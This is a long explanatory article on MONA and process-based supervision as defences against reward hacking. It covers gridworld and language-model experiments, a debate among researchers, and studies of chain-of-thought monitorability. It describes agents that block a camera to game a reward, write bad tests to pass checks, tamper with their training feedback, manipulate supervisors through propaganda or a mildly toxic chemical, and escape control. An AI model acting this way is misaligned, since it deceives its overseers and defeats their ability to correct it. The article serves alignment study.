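The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a toy world based on a 2015 example by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. The agent moves on a four-by-four grid and can push two boxes towards a hole in one corner. Each box in the hole earns 1 point, and each move subtracts 0.01. The designers want one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first uses one box to block the camera's view, it can get both boxes into the hole and score twice.

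The gaming plan takes more moves, but even 20 additional moves would reduce the score by only 0.2 points, while gaming adds 1 point. The plan is also longer than any in the language-model settings, and an episode can last up to 50 moves.

To calculate the approval, Farquhar and colleagues worked out the best policy under a reward that also subtracts a point for every box after the first. They then rated each move by how well that policy would do after it. These ratings simulate a supervisor who understands the task perfectly and wants the right thing. The agent with a credit horizon of one step pushed one box into the hole, while agents with long horizons learned to block the camera.

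Those agents came from an exact calculation that is only possible in very small worlds. The team also trained neural networks on the same task with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and released the data. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, read the final rates from it:

| Behaviour | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the camera and scores twice | 91.5% | 0.0% |
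| Pushes one box into the hole, as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Fails at the task | 0.7% | 0.1% |

MONA might have worked here simply because the agent never came across the gaming plan. MONA's approval steers the agent towards one box from the start, so it has less chance to try anything else. To separate this explanation from MONA's effect on incentives, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA from a network that already blocked the camera every time. Training replaced the blocking with the intended behaviour in about as many updates as an untrained network needed to learn the task. All three runs had similar results.

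This result matters in practice because developers usually start from a model with habits they didn't choose, but it comes from a gridworld with a perfect supervisor. The language-model experiments provide weaker evidence of the same kind. Under both methods, the models tried multi-step gaming in the coding task during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

### Longer horizons and worse approval

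A developer can also choose a credit horizon somewhere between one step and the whole task. Farquhar and colleagues give an objective that covers the whole range. Written so that a horizon of M = 1 is MONA, it is

E[r_I(s₁, a₁) + γ r_I(s₂, a₂) + … + γ^(M−1) r_I(s_M, a_M) + r_A(s_M, a_M)]

Training counts the real rewards for M steps and uses the supervisor's approval in place of all later rewards. If M reaches the end of the task, the supervisor has no later rewards to estimate, and the method becomes ordinary training. Unlike discounting, which reduces the weight of later rewards gradually, this objective counts nearby rewards heavily and leaves out the rest.

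When M is greater than 1, rewards outside a step's M-step window can still influence that step indirectly. With M = 2, for example, training credits step 1 with the reward for step 2. But training also credits step 2 with the reward for step 3, which shapes the agent's behaviour in step 2 and so has some influence on step 1. Farquhar and colleagues find the effect hard to predict, but suspect it is milder than that of openly optimising for the whole task.

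A longer horizon doesn't always raise the total reward. In a small decision problem constructed to show this, an agent that looks one step ahead ends up with 91 points, while an agent that looks two steps ahead ends up with −91 because it takes a path that is better for two steps and disastrous on the third. Only an agent whose horizon covers the whole task is certain to do at least as well as agents with shorter horizons.

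In Camera Dropbox, the team varied the horizon M from 1 to 50 steps. With perfect approval, a horizon of one step was enough to complete the task, and longer horizons made the agent more likely to block the camera. The team then added random noise to the supervisor's ratings. A wasted move lowers the reward by 0.01, so the supervisor's estimates for a good move and a pointless one often differ by only a few hundredths of a point. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.9, one of the levels tested, hides such differences. With noisy approval, the short-sighted agents performed worse and needed a longer horizon for the real reward for a box to guide them.

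Even with a lot of noise, the agent still did the job well without gaming at some horizons. Without any approval, it needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, but it gamed less than it did with very noisy approval, so very poor supervision can be worse than no supervision.

These safe middle horizons exist because gaming takes longer than honest work in this world. The team confirmed this by varying whether the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before gaming appeared. Developers of real systems won't know how many steps the shortest undetected trick would take, so they can't work out a safe horizon from that number. Farquhar and colleagues advise them to guess low. If cheating is quicker than doing the job, there may be no safe horizon longer than the supervisor's own foresight can support.

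### How realistic the tests are

The experiments show a clear effect, but in settings designed to produce it. A reader of the blog post asked for tests on tasks not chosen for being easy to game. Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, replied that the team had tried more realistic settings at first but had great difficulty getting any multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models, with or without MONA. Shah expected this to have become easier since then, but the core team had moved on to other work.

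In the coding task, Gemini 1.5 Flash had already had so much training in programming that it had little left to learn from simple problems. Farquhar and colleagues therefore told it that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an "incorrect solution", and let reinforcement learning overcome the instruction. They call this a non-trivial modification and believe it affected what the model tried in subtle ways. A model initially told to write bad code may learn to write bad tests more easily than one without that instruction. Both methods began from the same instruction, so this is more of a problem for estimating how often gaming would occur elsewhere than for comparing the two methods.

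The two language-model tasks are also only two steps long, so they compare a credit horizon of one step with one of two. The agents in Zhang's survey had much longer tasks. Over many steps, a short-sighted agent depends on its supervisor far more often, and a long-sighted agent has many more ways to set up later rewards. Camera Dropbox is long enough, but it doesn't involve language or a realistic supervisor.

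A fourth setting, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, gave no clear result. Each agent had a private limit, the most an item was worth to it. Each was guaranteed the higher limit in half of the auctions, so both could profit by taking turns to win for almost nothing. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to produce this collusion and MONA to prevent it.

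The ordinary agents experimented with revealing their limits, some openly and others through the size of the opening bid. Their rewards jumped when they did this, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as the MONA agents did. There was therefore no stable gaming for MONA to prevent. The team attributes this to the difficulty of training two agents at once over long episodes. The result also shows that agents trained on later rewards don't always keep using a profitable trick after they find it.

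Another reader asked whether MONA is any better than letting the supervising AI choose the actions itself. If the agent only learns to do what its supervisor would have done, a developer could skip the training. Shah answered that the true score rose during MONA training in both language-model tasks, so the agent had learned something its untrained copy couldn't do. This argument works for the loan task, where the agent and the supervisor began as the same model. Shah conceded that it doesn't quite work for the coding task, because the supervisor had no instruction to program badly. Part of the feedback also came from outside the supervisor, such as whether the program passed the tests.

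Readers of the post discussed a longer task, in which an agent uses a computer to book a restaurant table. Shah guessed that an inattentive supervisor might approve a click on "Menu" when the agent should have clicked on "Book". But the supervisor can see the history, so they would then approve going back and probably wouldn't repeat the mistake straight away. The agent would be somewhat inefficient but still useful. Shah would even let the supervisor see the page that each click opens, since this prevents many silly errors and seems safe. That loosens the rule against observing consequences, but only by one step. Shah didn't say how such an agent would compare with one trained on whether the booking succeeded.

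Heath's follow-up work, from March 2026, uses the same gridworld. Its figures for ordinary training and MONA come from the original team's data, so they confirm what those data contain but are not a second run of the experiment. Heath's own runs replaced the perfect supervisor with a learned one and lasted at most 3,072 training steps, against about a million in the original. They provide evidence about how much competence the agent keeps when approval is imperfect, but don't test whether MONA's protection holds in larger models or longer tasks.

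### When its developers would use it

Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and advised improving monitoring first. Those systems rarely gamed their rewards in ways that did serious harm, and a developer who noticed a problem could usually patch it. But to patch an agent, the developer has to notice the bad behaviour, find a change to the reward that removes it without breaking the agent, and be able to replace the old agent with the new one, all before any serious damage occurs. The researchers expect each of these steps to become harder as agents improve.

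They would make an exception for a developer who cares a great deal about one safety property, can't tolerate even a few disguised failures, and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. Training against a weak monitor leaves the failures that the monitor can't detect. In one of their examples, a developer trains an agent to make money online. The agent discovers ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code in its emails. Ordinary training against the scanner might teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent would learn to do this only if compressing the code looked useful to the supervisor at the time, and there is no obvious reason why it should.

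The developer also has to choose the size of a step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making it no larger than the supervisor can judge accurately, and smaller, by a safe margin, than the smallest step in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. For a weak agent, a single reply or a single request to a website may be small enough. For an agent much more capable than its supervisors, a safe step could be very small, and nobody knows how small. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA may be necessary for such an agent, but not sufficient.

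A MONA agent gives up some of the measured reward by design, so it will usually score lower than an ordinary agent on the developer's own measure. In the coding task, the MONA agent was better despite its lower score, and the team could tell only because they had kept a set of good tests out of the training. The developers with the most reason to use MONA lack a trustworthy measure of results, so they would have no such tests to check the agent against.

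## Whether the danger only moves into the supervisor's judgement

MONA changes which rewards reinforce a step, but the supervisor still has to judge where the step will lead. In 2020, before the MONA paper, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that relying on this judgement brings back most of the danger. A supervisor who approves of an action because of its expected results is still rating results, only before they happen. If the results will look good only because the agent has manipulated someone, the supervisor may approve the steps that lead to them. Training will then reinforce those steps even with a credit horizon of one.

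Rohin Shah defended short-sighted training in a long public exchange with Ngo. By the end they agreed on what their disagreement was but had not resolved it.

### A reward to match any approval

Ngo began with some algebra. Write M(s, a) for the supervisor's approval of action a in situation s. For any M, however the supervisor arrives at it, there is a reward function whose optimal long-run value function is M. (The optimal long-run value of an action is the return from taking it and then acting as well as possible until the task ends.) If the action leads to situation s′, that reward is

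R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. At the last step nothing follows, so the reward is simply the approval. One step earlier, the agent receives its approval minus the discounted value of the best approval available next, and then goes on to earn that best approval. The two cancel and leave M(s, a). The same thing happens at every earlier step.

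Suppose a task has two steps and γ = 1. The supervisor gives an approval of 0.8 to one possible first step, A, and 0.7 to another, B. The best second step has an approval of 0.6 after A and 0.9 after B.

| First step | Approval | Best approval at the second step | Derived reward for the first step | Total derived reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.7 |

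An agent trained on the total derived reward ranks A above B, just as a short-sighted agent trained on approval does. Adding up the approvals themselves would give 1.4 for A and 1.6 for B, ranking B first. The derived reward avoids this by subtracting in advance the approval the agent is about to earn.

So a developer can't make an agent safe just by shortening its credit horizon. If the derived reward would make the best far-sighted agent dangerous, the approval it came from would make the best short-sighted agent dangerous in the same way. Short-sighted training also doesn't necessarily produce short-sighted thinking. If a supervisor approves of chess moves according to how likely they are to win, the agent will do best by working out which moves win, and it has to look ahead to do that. Shah agreed, and didn't count short-sighted thinking among the method's benefits.

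The equivalence assumes the agent can't influence its own training, as Ngo acknowledged. Suppose B also lets the agent add 0.5 to the feedback it receives at the second step. A short-sighted agent still compares 0.8 with 0.7 at the first step and picks A. An agent trained on the total derived reward now compares 0.8 with 1.2 and picks B. This is multi-step tampering, and the two kinds of training lead to different choices when it is possible.

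Ngo doubted that the difference would matter much in practice. Even basic precautions would make it hard for an agent to reach the code that trains it, so it is unlikely to do so by accident. An agent that did it on purpose would already have intentions that developers should have prevented, and Ngo didn't expect short-sighted training to help much with those. Ordinary agents in REALab did discover tampering through trial and error, but they only had to move a block. Ngo's doubt therefore deserves more weight when a developer protects the feedback well.

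A second limit is that nobody would write the derived reward. To calculate it, a developer would need the supervisor's approval for every action the agent could take next, and anyone who has that already knows which actions are useful. Shah objected that converting approval into a reward discards this knowledge and leaves the agent to work it out again. Developers usually write simple rewards, such as a point for each berry collected, and Shah was worried about those.

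Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, thought the equivalence was too general to support the criticism, because every way of behaving, even picking actions at random, is optimal for some reward function. The existence of a matching reward function therefore doesn't show whether an agent will seize resources or deceive anyone. To show that it will, a critic has to make a specific claim about how supervisors decide what to approve.

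### Propaganda in a novel

Ngo's other argument is about an agent that has to write a bestselling novel while its supervisor approves or disapproves of one paragraph at a time. Even if nobody can manipulate a reader in a single paragraph, the agent could plan a sequence of paragraphs that make a good novel but together contain a lot of propaganda in favour of AI.

The quality of the first paragraph depends on how the book will continue, so the supervisor has to predict the remaining paragraphs to rate it. A good prediction includes the propaganda, which slightly sways the supervisor into giving the first paragraph a slightly higher rating. Training then reinforces planning to manipulate the supervisor, even though the first paragraph received no reward from later steps.

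Perhaps the supervisor could foresee propaganda without imagining it in detail. Ngo replied that such a supervisor couldn't tell whether the propaganda would help the book sell. The propaganda also has to be manipulation that the supervisor wouldn't recognise in advance, because otherwise a developer could penalise it under ordinary training and wouldn't need a short credit horizon.

Alternatively, the supervisor's predictions might be too vague to contain anything persuasive. But then the supervisor can't reward plans that depend on details too fine to predict. In Ngo's example, an agent building a rocket in a simulation makes particular nuts and bolts months before it uses them, and a supervisor who can't foresee the need for them can't approve of making them. Ngo thinks that engineering depends on exact details more than persuasion does. If so, predictions too vague to contain propaganda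 would usually also be too vague for training an agent to do engineering.

This is the dilemma. A supervisor with sharp foresight is open to manipulation by the plans they foresee, and a supervisor with blurred foresight can't train an agent to carry out difficult plans. (Ngo also argued that rating actions without seeing their results makes training much harder in general, which is a separate complaint about competence.)

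Evan Hubinger, who was also in the discussion, pointed out an exception. A developer can train the agent to copy what a supervisor would do in its place and score it only on how close the copy is. Nobody then evaluates the consequences of the action, so the propaganda doesn't raise the agent's score unless the supervisor would have written it too. Ngo accepted this as reasonable but didn't expect agents trained by imitation to keep up with agents trained in other ways.

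The novel is an unusually favourable example for Ngo, because an accurate prediction of a persuasive text reproduces the text, which can then persuade the supervisor. Most ways of corrupting a supervisor's judgement, such as bribery, work only once they happen, so a supervisor can foresee them clearly without being affected.

### Small errors in approval

Shah agreed with Ngo that a developer who could specify the right reward would be at a serious disadvantage if they used approval instead, and that perfect approval could be converted into a perfect reward, at least when there aren't many possible actions. But Shah's argument was about what happens when the feedback is slightly wrong, as it always will be.

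Almost any simple reward gives a capable agent reasons to gain power. An agent that earns a point per berry can collect more berries if it controls more land and tools and nobody can switch it off. A small mistake in the reward can therefore be catastrophic. A small mistake in approval is less likely to be, because the agent gains nothing from a step towards seizing the land unless the supervisor approves of it. Shah also mentioned a well-known case in which an agent trained to play a boat-racing game drove in circles for points instead of racing. A person asked to approve each action would not have approved of driving in circles.

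Ngo answered that this compares bad rewards with good approval. If the supervisor approves of actions to the extent that they lead to more berries, and predicts correctly, the agent again has a strong incentive to acquire land. Most approval functions may well be harmless, but Ngo saw no benefit in that if the harmless ones can't get useful work out of an agent. And a supervisor who would notice a power grab when approving actions could also notice and penalise it when giving rewards.

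Shah granted that a human who gave the rewards by hand might also have stopped the boat, but thought that people are better at approving of actions than at assigning rewards. Ngo thought this was true only when people already know what the agent should do. When an agent has to find new strategies, people can recognise a good result long before they can say which actions lead to it. Ngo did see one practical benefit in approval, since it forces supervisors to keep watching the agent, but doubted that anyone would adopt the method for that reason, because working out the likely effects of every action takes so much effort.

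At first Shah also suggested that the supervisor could wait until the end of an attempt, see how it turned out, and then approve of each action separately. Ngo objected that this would give up the protection. If the first N actions manipulate the supervisor into admiring the situation that follows, the supervisor will look back and approve of all N. The supervisor has then assigned credit just as an ordinary training algorithm would. Ngo called this "semi-myopia" and thought it would make the agent more competent but easier to corrupt.

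MONA's rule against basing approval on observed results is consistent with Ngo's position here. An appendix to the MONA paper describes a range of ways to construct approval. Heath summarises the underlying conjecture as being that safety falls steadily as approval depends more on achieved outcomes, until the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

Turner had another reason to think approval is safer. A dangerous plan has many steps, and the supervisor would have to rate each one above its alternatives, so many roughly independent judgements would have to go wrong in the same direction. Ngo denied that the judgements are independent, because the supervisor always asks whether an action will lead to a result the supervisor likes. One false belief about which results are good would bias all the ratings in the same way.

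Abram Demski, a researcher who partly agreed with Ngo, suggested that training should still go well if the errors in a trusted supervisor's answers are random and independent. But he thought the agent could go as badly wrong as under ordinary training if one wrong conclusion about human values influences many other judgements. The random noise that Farquhar and colleagues added to the ratings in Camera Dropbox resembles the first kind of error, so their experiment gives little evidence about a supervisor who is consistently mistaken.

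Shah eventually traced the disagreement to how people judge actions. Ngo thinks they predict outcomes and evaluate them. Shah thinks they mostly rely on habits and rules of thumb, and predict consequences only when something is new. Most people reject killing one person to give five others their organs, and they don't usually decide this by comparing outcomes. If supervisors can recognise good steps in this way, they don't need to foresee the agent's manipulation.

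Shah also expected the supervisor to be more capable than the agent. For example, a human could get help from several AI systems, or judge a debate in which one AI system points out flaws in another's proposals. A developer who wants an agent to surpass even such a supervisor is counting on the agent to generalise well beyond its feedback. In that case, Shah expected short-sighted training to be little better than ordinary training, if at all. Ngo had also been assuming a stronger supervisor, and replied that the answer depends on what happens inside a supervisor made up of people and AI systems. The exchange ended there, and neither had evidence on that point.

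Ngo was right that a short credit horizon guarantees nothing on its own, but the later experiments count against the stronger claim that manipulation is just as much of a problem for a competent short-sighted agent. In MONA's coding task, the short-sighted agent avoided the multi-step gaming and still wrote better programs than the ordinary one. But its supervisor needed only a mild preference for varied tests, which is close to what Shah meant by a rule of thumb, and nothing in the task resembled foreseeing a rocket's bolts. Ngo's dilemma remains a serious problem for work in which a supervisor has to follow a long plan in detail to see why its first step is good, and no experiment described so far includes such work.

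### Foreseeing the result but not the route

Filan raised the example of the novel with Lindner in their AXRP interview. Lindner accepted that a manipulative agent could get the highest possible approval, even under short-sighted training. But training changes an agent in small steps from where it starts, and Lindner thought these steps were much less likely to produce such an agent. The example begins with an agent that already plans far ahead and wants to manipulate its supervisor.

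Filan was less sure, and made up a case in which small steps would be enough. An AI that designs chemicals happens to produce one that is slightly neurotoxic and makes people feel good. The supervisor foresees being woozy and giving a thumbs-up, and takes the predicted thumbs-up as a sign that the AI is on the right track. The supervisor therefore approves the chemical, and next time a slightly more toxic one does better. Lindner had no argument against this story and said that the outcome reward was "leaking into the approval feedback".

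Lindner did think imagining the future from a distance offers some protection. A supervisor who watched a simulation of themselves taking the chemical and then approving of it would be more suspicious than one who had already taken it.

Filan then worked out that this sort of failure happens only when the supervisor correctly predicts that an odd step will lead to a high score but doesn't notice how the agent will get it. A supervisor who doesn't foresee the score has no reason to approve of the step, and one who foresees both the score and the bad route to it will disapprove. Lindner agreed but found it hard to think of realistic cases, because a person who can predict the future that well will usually see the route too.

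Some forms of approval bring the outcome reward forward. Filan and Lindner both mentioned prediction markets, in which traders bet on a result. If a developer used the market's price as approval, the price would rise if even some of the traders knew that a trick would work. Filan also described an agent that sets up another optimiser, such as a computer program or a company, and tells it to make a profit. The supervisor can be confident that the company will pursue profit without having any idea how. Lindner agreed that this also brings the outcome reward forward, and had no general answer for designing approval that avoids it.

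A ban on creating optimisers would be hard to enforce, since even asking a friend for help creates one in Filan's loose sense. Capable agents also delegate as part of their ordinary work. If an agent proposes hiring a contractor with a good record, the supervisor is likely to approve because of the record, without knowing how the contractor gets results. People routinely rely on this kind of trust, and it puts the supervisor in the position Filan described.

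Heath's learned supervisor for Camera Dropbox predicts results, but it is a weak test of this problem. Heath trained one model to estimate how likely a move was to belong to an attempt that ended as intended, and another to estimate how likely it was to belong to one that ended in gaming. The approval was the first estimate minus the second. The best version produced no gaming, but its agent behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes, against 99.9% with perfect approval, which Heath attributes to too little training. An agent that usually fails at the task has few chances to show whether it would game it. The supervisor had also learned from examples which results came from blocking the camera. A model that predicted only how many boxes would score would be closer to the case that worries Filan.

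One commenter on the MONA blog post granted that a clever enough agent might leave a human rater so confused that approval no longer had anything to do with useful work. The commenter still defended the method, because it should be easier to fool the rater about the end result of a task lasting weeks than about a single step. This seems right for most tasks, and it is a reason to prefer step ratings even when the supervisor isn't reliable, provided each step is small enough to understand.

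### The thinking inside a step

Ngo's arguments concern what the supervisor rewards, while Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, worries more about what the agent becomes as it earns those rewards. Each step an agent proposes is the outcome of thinking that nobody has seen, even if the steps alone look like a sensible process. On this view the developer is still training on outcomes, one step at a time, and Byrnes called the name "process-based" almost "a shell game".

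Training rewards whatever thinking leads to a better proposal. If a step allows the agent an hour of private thought, that includes setting subgoals, planning ahead, inventing strategies and knowing what it is confused about. It also includes working out in detail how an auditor would react to each possible proposal. Byrnes considers this last skill a fairly benign form of manipulation if the agent uses it only to win approval, but thinks the agent might learn from it to manipulate people in other ways. An agent trained this way would have most of the abilities it needed to pursue a harmful goal if it ever acquired one.

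If short-sighted training worked perfectly, the agent wouldn't want anything beyond its next rating. To show how strange this would be, Byrnes imagines an employee who believes, before sending each email, that the world is about to end and that the boss will then judge the draft at the gates of heaven. The employee keeps believing this even though the world never ends. Even lazy or selfish people don't think like this, because they expect to live with the consequences of what they send.

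Through goal misgeneralization, an agent may learn a goal that fits the rewards in training but isn't the one its developers intended. The difference appears only in new situations. Byrnes thinks that a capable agent trained on approval would probably acquire some long-term goals in this way. Auditors care about what a proposal would lead to, so predicting its outcomes helps the agent predict their ratings. Expecting certain outcomes therefore goes together with high ratings, and the agent may come to value those outcomes for their own sake.

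Byrnes argues that training may not remove such goals. He concedes that the agent's rating would drop whenever it gave up some approval now for something later. But during training, the step that leads to a good future is usually also the one the auditor likes, so ratings strengthen the long-term goal along with everything else that led to the step. Byrnes also expects the learning algorithm to keep the first goal it finds that accounts for the rewards, even if others would account for them equally well.

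The two motives might lead to different behaviour only in a situation unlike anything in training, such as the agent's first real chance to escape control. A sufficiently capable agent could succeed at the first attempt, and a low rating afterwards would be too late. The control incentives in Theorem 3.1 aren't relevant here, because the theorem describes what training rewards, not which goals an agent happens to learn.

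In a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour in training to gain power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he thinks that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to acquire goals that reach beyond the episode, the period of activity over which training counts rewards. He thinks this is true both for long episodes and for short ones designed to produce long-term optimisation. MONA's one-step training with far-sighted approval seems to fit the second description. A short credit horizon may therefore do little to keep an agent's own goals short-term if the supervisor keeps rewarding it for thinking ahead.

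Karnofsky accepts that an agent could still learn bad goals under process supervision, but considers this "noticeably less likely" than trouble from rewarding unintended outcomes. Karnofsky also suggests that misleading substitutes for the intended goal might do less harm under process supervision than under outcome supervision. Byrnes allows that this may be true, but describes it as a claim that outcome supervision is even worse. If true, the claim would be reason enough for a developer who must choose between the two to prefer process supervision, but it does little to show whether either is safe enough for a very capable agent.

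Much depends on how the agent learned its abilities. Byrnes has in mind future systems that learn mainly by reinforcement and plan with a model of the world, roughly as people do. He would be much less worried about a system that learned almost everything by imitating human text, with very little reinforcement learning. Such a system would probably plan only in ways typical of humans, and humans don't typically plan coups against humanity. But most of the safety would then come from the imitation, and Byrnes doubts that imitation alone could produce the most powerful systems.

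Byrnes would look for other protections against bad goals. A developer could set traps to catch the agent's failed attempts at harmful plans and penalise the attempts, but would have to make sure that the agent learned to dislike such plans and not merely getting caught. Byrnes prefers methods that act directly on an agent's internal motivations. These protections are compatible with short-sighted training, though Byrnes doesn't think such training makes them any easier.

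### Reasoning that no longer shows

Byrnes stops worrying about sudden betrayals if each step contains only a little hidden computation, but doubts that such an agent could get much useful work done. Current language models seem to offer a way around this problem because they write out much of their reasoning as text, called a chain of thought, before they act. A supervisor could read this text and perhaps treat each part as a separate step. The amount of hidden thinking would then depend on how much the model can do without writing anything down.

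That amount is growing. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) examines two indirect measures of how well a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing: how capable the model is without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. Models that predict text better before any further training also reason better without writing, as do models with certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

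The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before release, reports a similar trend. Its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the now common practice of having one AI system review another's actions and written reasoning. The institute had warned in May 2026 that the foundations of such oversight were likely to erode. In December, the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties this oversight depends on were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

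Both organisations were studying how to catch misbehaviour, and neither compared short-sighted with ordinary training. Their findings matter most for Ought's version of process supervision, because each step can contain more unexplained computation if the model gets better at silent reasoning and the developer keeps the steps the same size. The findings weaken Karnofsky's version less, because it never required anybody to follow the agent's thinking. That design always allowed hidden thinking before each proposal and carried the risk that some of this thinking would be about the agent's auditors.

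## Right answers and right reasoning: the evidence from mathematics

Ngo expected agents to learn much less from ratings of their actions than from results. Most measurements of this difference come from mathematics, where a program can check the answer and a person can check the working. In the early experiments, supervising steps reduced accuracy little or not at all, and sometimes improved it. Yet by 2025, prominent papers described training models on final answers without supervising the steps.

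### Grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems the model answers incorrectly. Trace error is the share of correct answers whose written reasoning contains at least one mistake. Human annotators estimated trace error from 200 correctly answered problems per model.

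In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. A model trained on final answers correctly answered 12, but its working included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day". A student who read this solution would get the right answer but a confusing explanation.

For outcome supervision, the researchers started with a model whose prompt contained only five worked examples. The model wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and they trained it to imitate the ones that reached the right answer. They repeated this for up to five rounds. For process supervision, they trained the model to imitate the dataset's own worked solutions. This counts as supervising the process because those solutions show the model each step, but nobody rated the steps that the model itself wrote.

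In the tests, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem. Its final answer was either the most common answer among them or the one a reward model favoured.

| Training | Choice of answer | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Worked solutions | Most common | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
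| Worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Worked solutions, then final answers | Outcome reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| Worked solutions, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Worked solutions, then process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

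The two kinds of supervision had nearly equal error rates on final answers: 23.5% for outcome supervision and 22.3% for process supervision without a reward model, and 16.6% and 14.8% with one. Outcome supervision also needed much less written annotation, because a final answer takes one to four tokens to write and a worked solution takes hundreds. But among solutions that reached the correct answer, flawed reasoning was roughly twice as common with outcome supervision, and nearly three times as common when a reward model chose the answer.

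Uesato and colleagues summarise this by comparing the best trace error from training directly on final answers, 12.4%, with 3.8% for their best process-based method. That comparison exaggerates the effect of the training signal, because the 3.8% model began by imitating the dataset's worked solutions, while the 12.4% model saw only five of them, in its prompt. A model that imitated worked solutions and then trained on final answers had a trace error of 3.7%. The fairer comparison is between the 12.4% model and one trained on the scores of an outcome reward model, which had a trace error of 5.5%, because both had the same starting point and the same method of choosing answers.

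Even that difference is uncertain, because the raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. The 12.4% could be as low as 2.1% or as high as 22.8%. The lower end of each range counts only the mistakes that both raters marked, and the upper end counts those that either rater marked.

The model in the last row of the table comes closest to short-sighted training, since each step was credited only with its own score. Its final-answer error was within 0.2 percentage points of the best model's. The gap was larger when each model gave a single solution, with no alternatives to select from. The short-sighted model then had 34.4% error, compared with 31.2% for the model trained on the outcome reward model's scores and 35.0% for the one trained directly on final answers. Limiting credit to one step therefore raised the error by about 3 points at most. The step scorer was also at a disadvantage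 because it learned from only 1,560 annotated solutions. These were too few to train it from scratch, so the researchers started it from the outcome reward model.

### An outcome model that learned to check steps

The 5.5% result is surprising because the outcome reward model learned only from final answers. A correct first step counted as incorrect if an arithmetic slip five lines later made the final answer wrong.

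Even so, its predictions agreed with human labels of the steps 85% of the time, but with the kind of label it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that judging the steps was easier to learn. A model can predict whether a solution will end in the right answer either by working out the answer itself or by looking for mistakes in the steps so far. Looking for mistakes takes less computation and predicts the result nearly as well.

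Trace error can test this explanation because it is measured only on solutions with the right answer. A reward model that checked only answers could not have told those solutions apart. But when the outcome reward model chose among solutions from the model trained to imitate worked examples, trace error fell from 11.4% to 4.4%.

A developer could therefore get much of the benefit of step ratings without paying anyone to rate steps. But this worked because bad steps in arithmetic rarely lead to right answers. If bad steps often led to high scores, an outcome reward model would probably learn to favour them.

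### Choosing among solutions to harder problems

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and far more human feedback. They fine-tuned GPT-4 to write solutions, one step per line, to problems from MATH, a dataset of difficult mathematics problems. People then labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The labellers saw the correct final answer, though not a reference solution, so their labels weren't approval in the sense used in the safety argument.

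The team mostly showed the labellers solutions that the current step scorer rated highly but that reached a wrong answer, so each contained a mistake the scorer had missed. In a smaller experiment, labels on solutions chosen this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on solutions chosen at random.

To test the two kinds of reward model, the researchers had one fixed model write many solutions to each of 500 test problems. Each reward model picked one solution per problem, and a program checked its answer. The process reward model's picks had the correct answer 78.2% of the time. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than taking the most common answer, and it fell further behind the process reward model as the number of solutions increased. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and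 the most common answer 61.3%.

These reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled comparison with much smaller models. They labelled one set of solutions in three ways, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. One small model learned from labels on each step, another from the large model's label for the whole solution, and another from a check of the final answer. Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size. Whole-solution labels did better than the answer check, which marks solutions correct even when they reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

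The researchers attribute the advantage of step feedback to credit assignment. On hard problems most attempts contain an error somewhere, so learning that another attempt failed provides little information, while a step label shows where it went wrong. They think Uesato and colleagues found hardly any difference in final answers because a small amount of step feedback performs about as well as a large amount of outcome feedback, and the advantage appears only with more step labels.

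Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performs better. If that were true in general, supervising steps would not reduce competence, and developers would do it out of self-interest.

The experiment supports a narrower claim, because it compared two ways of training a grader and never used reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions. That model therefore had no opportunity to learn which solutions the grader scored highly. A grader that is reliable on such a model's solutions may be much less reliable once the model has been trained for thousands of updates to raise its scores. Lightman and colleagues called this training a natural next step and deliberately left it out. They also said it was unknown how far their results would hold outside mathematics.

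### Why mathematics may flatter step ratings

Uesato and colleagues warn that a wrong step in mathematics usually lowers the chance of a right answer, and this caveat applies to all these findings. A supervisor who marks down wrong steps in a proof also steers the model towards correct answers, so the developer gives up almost no competence.

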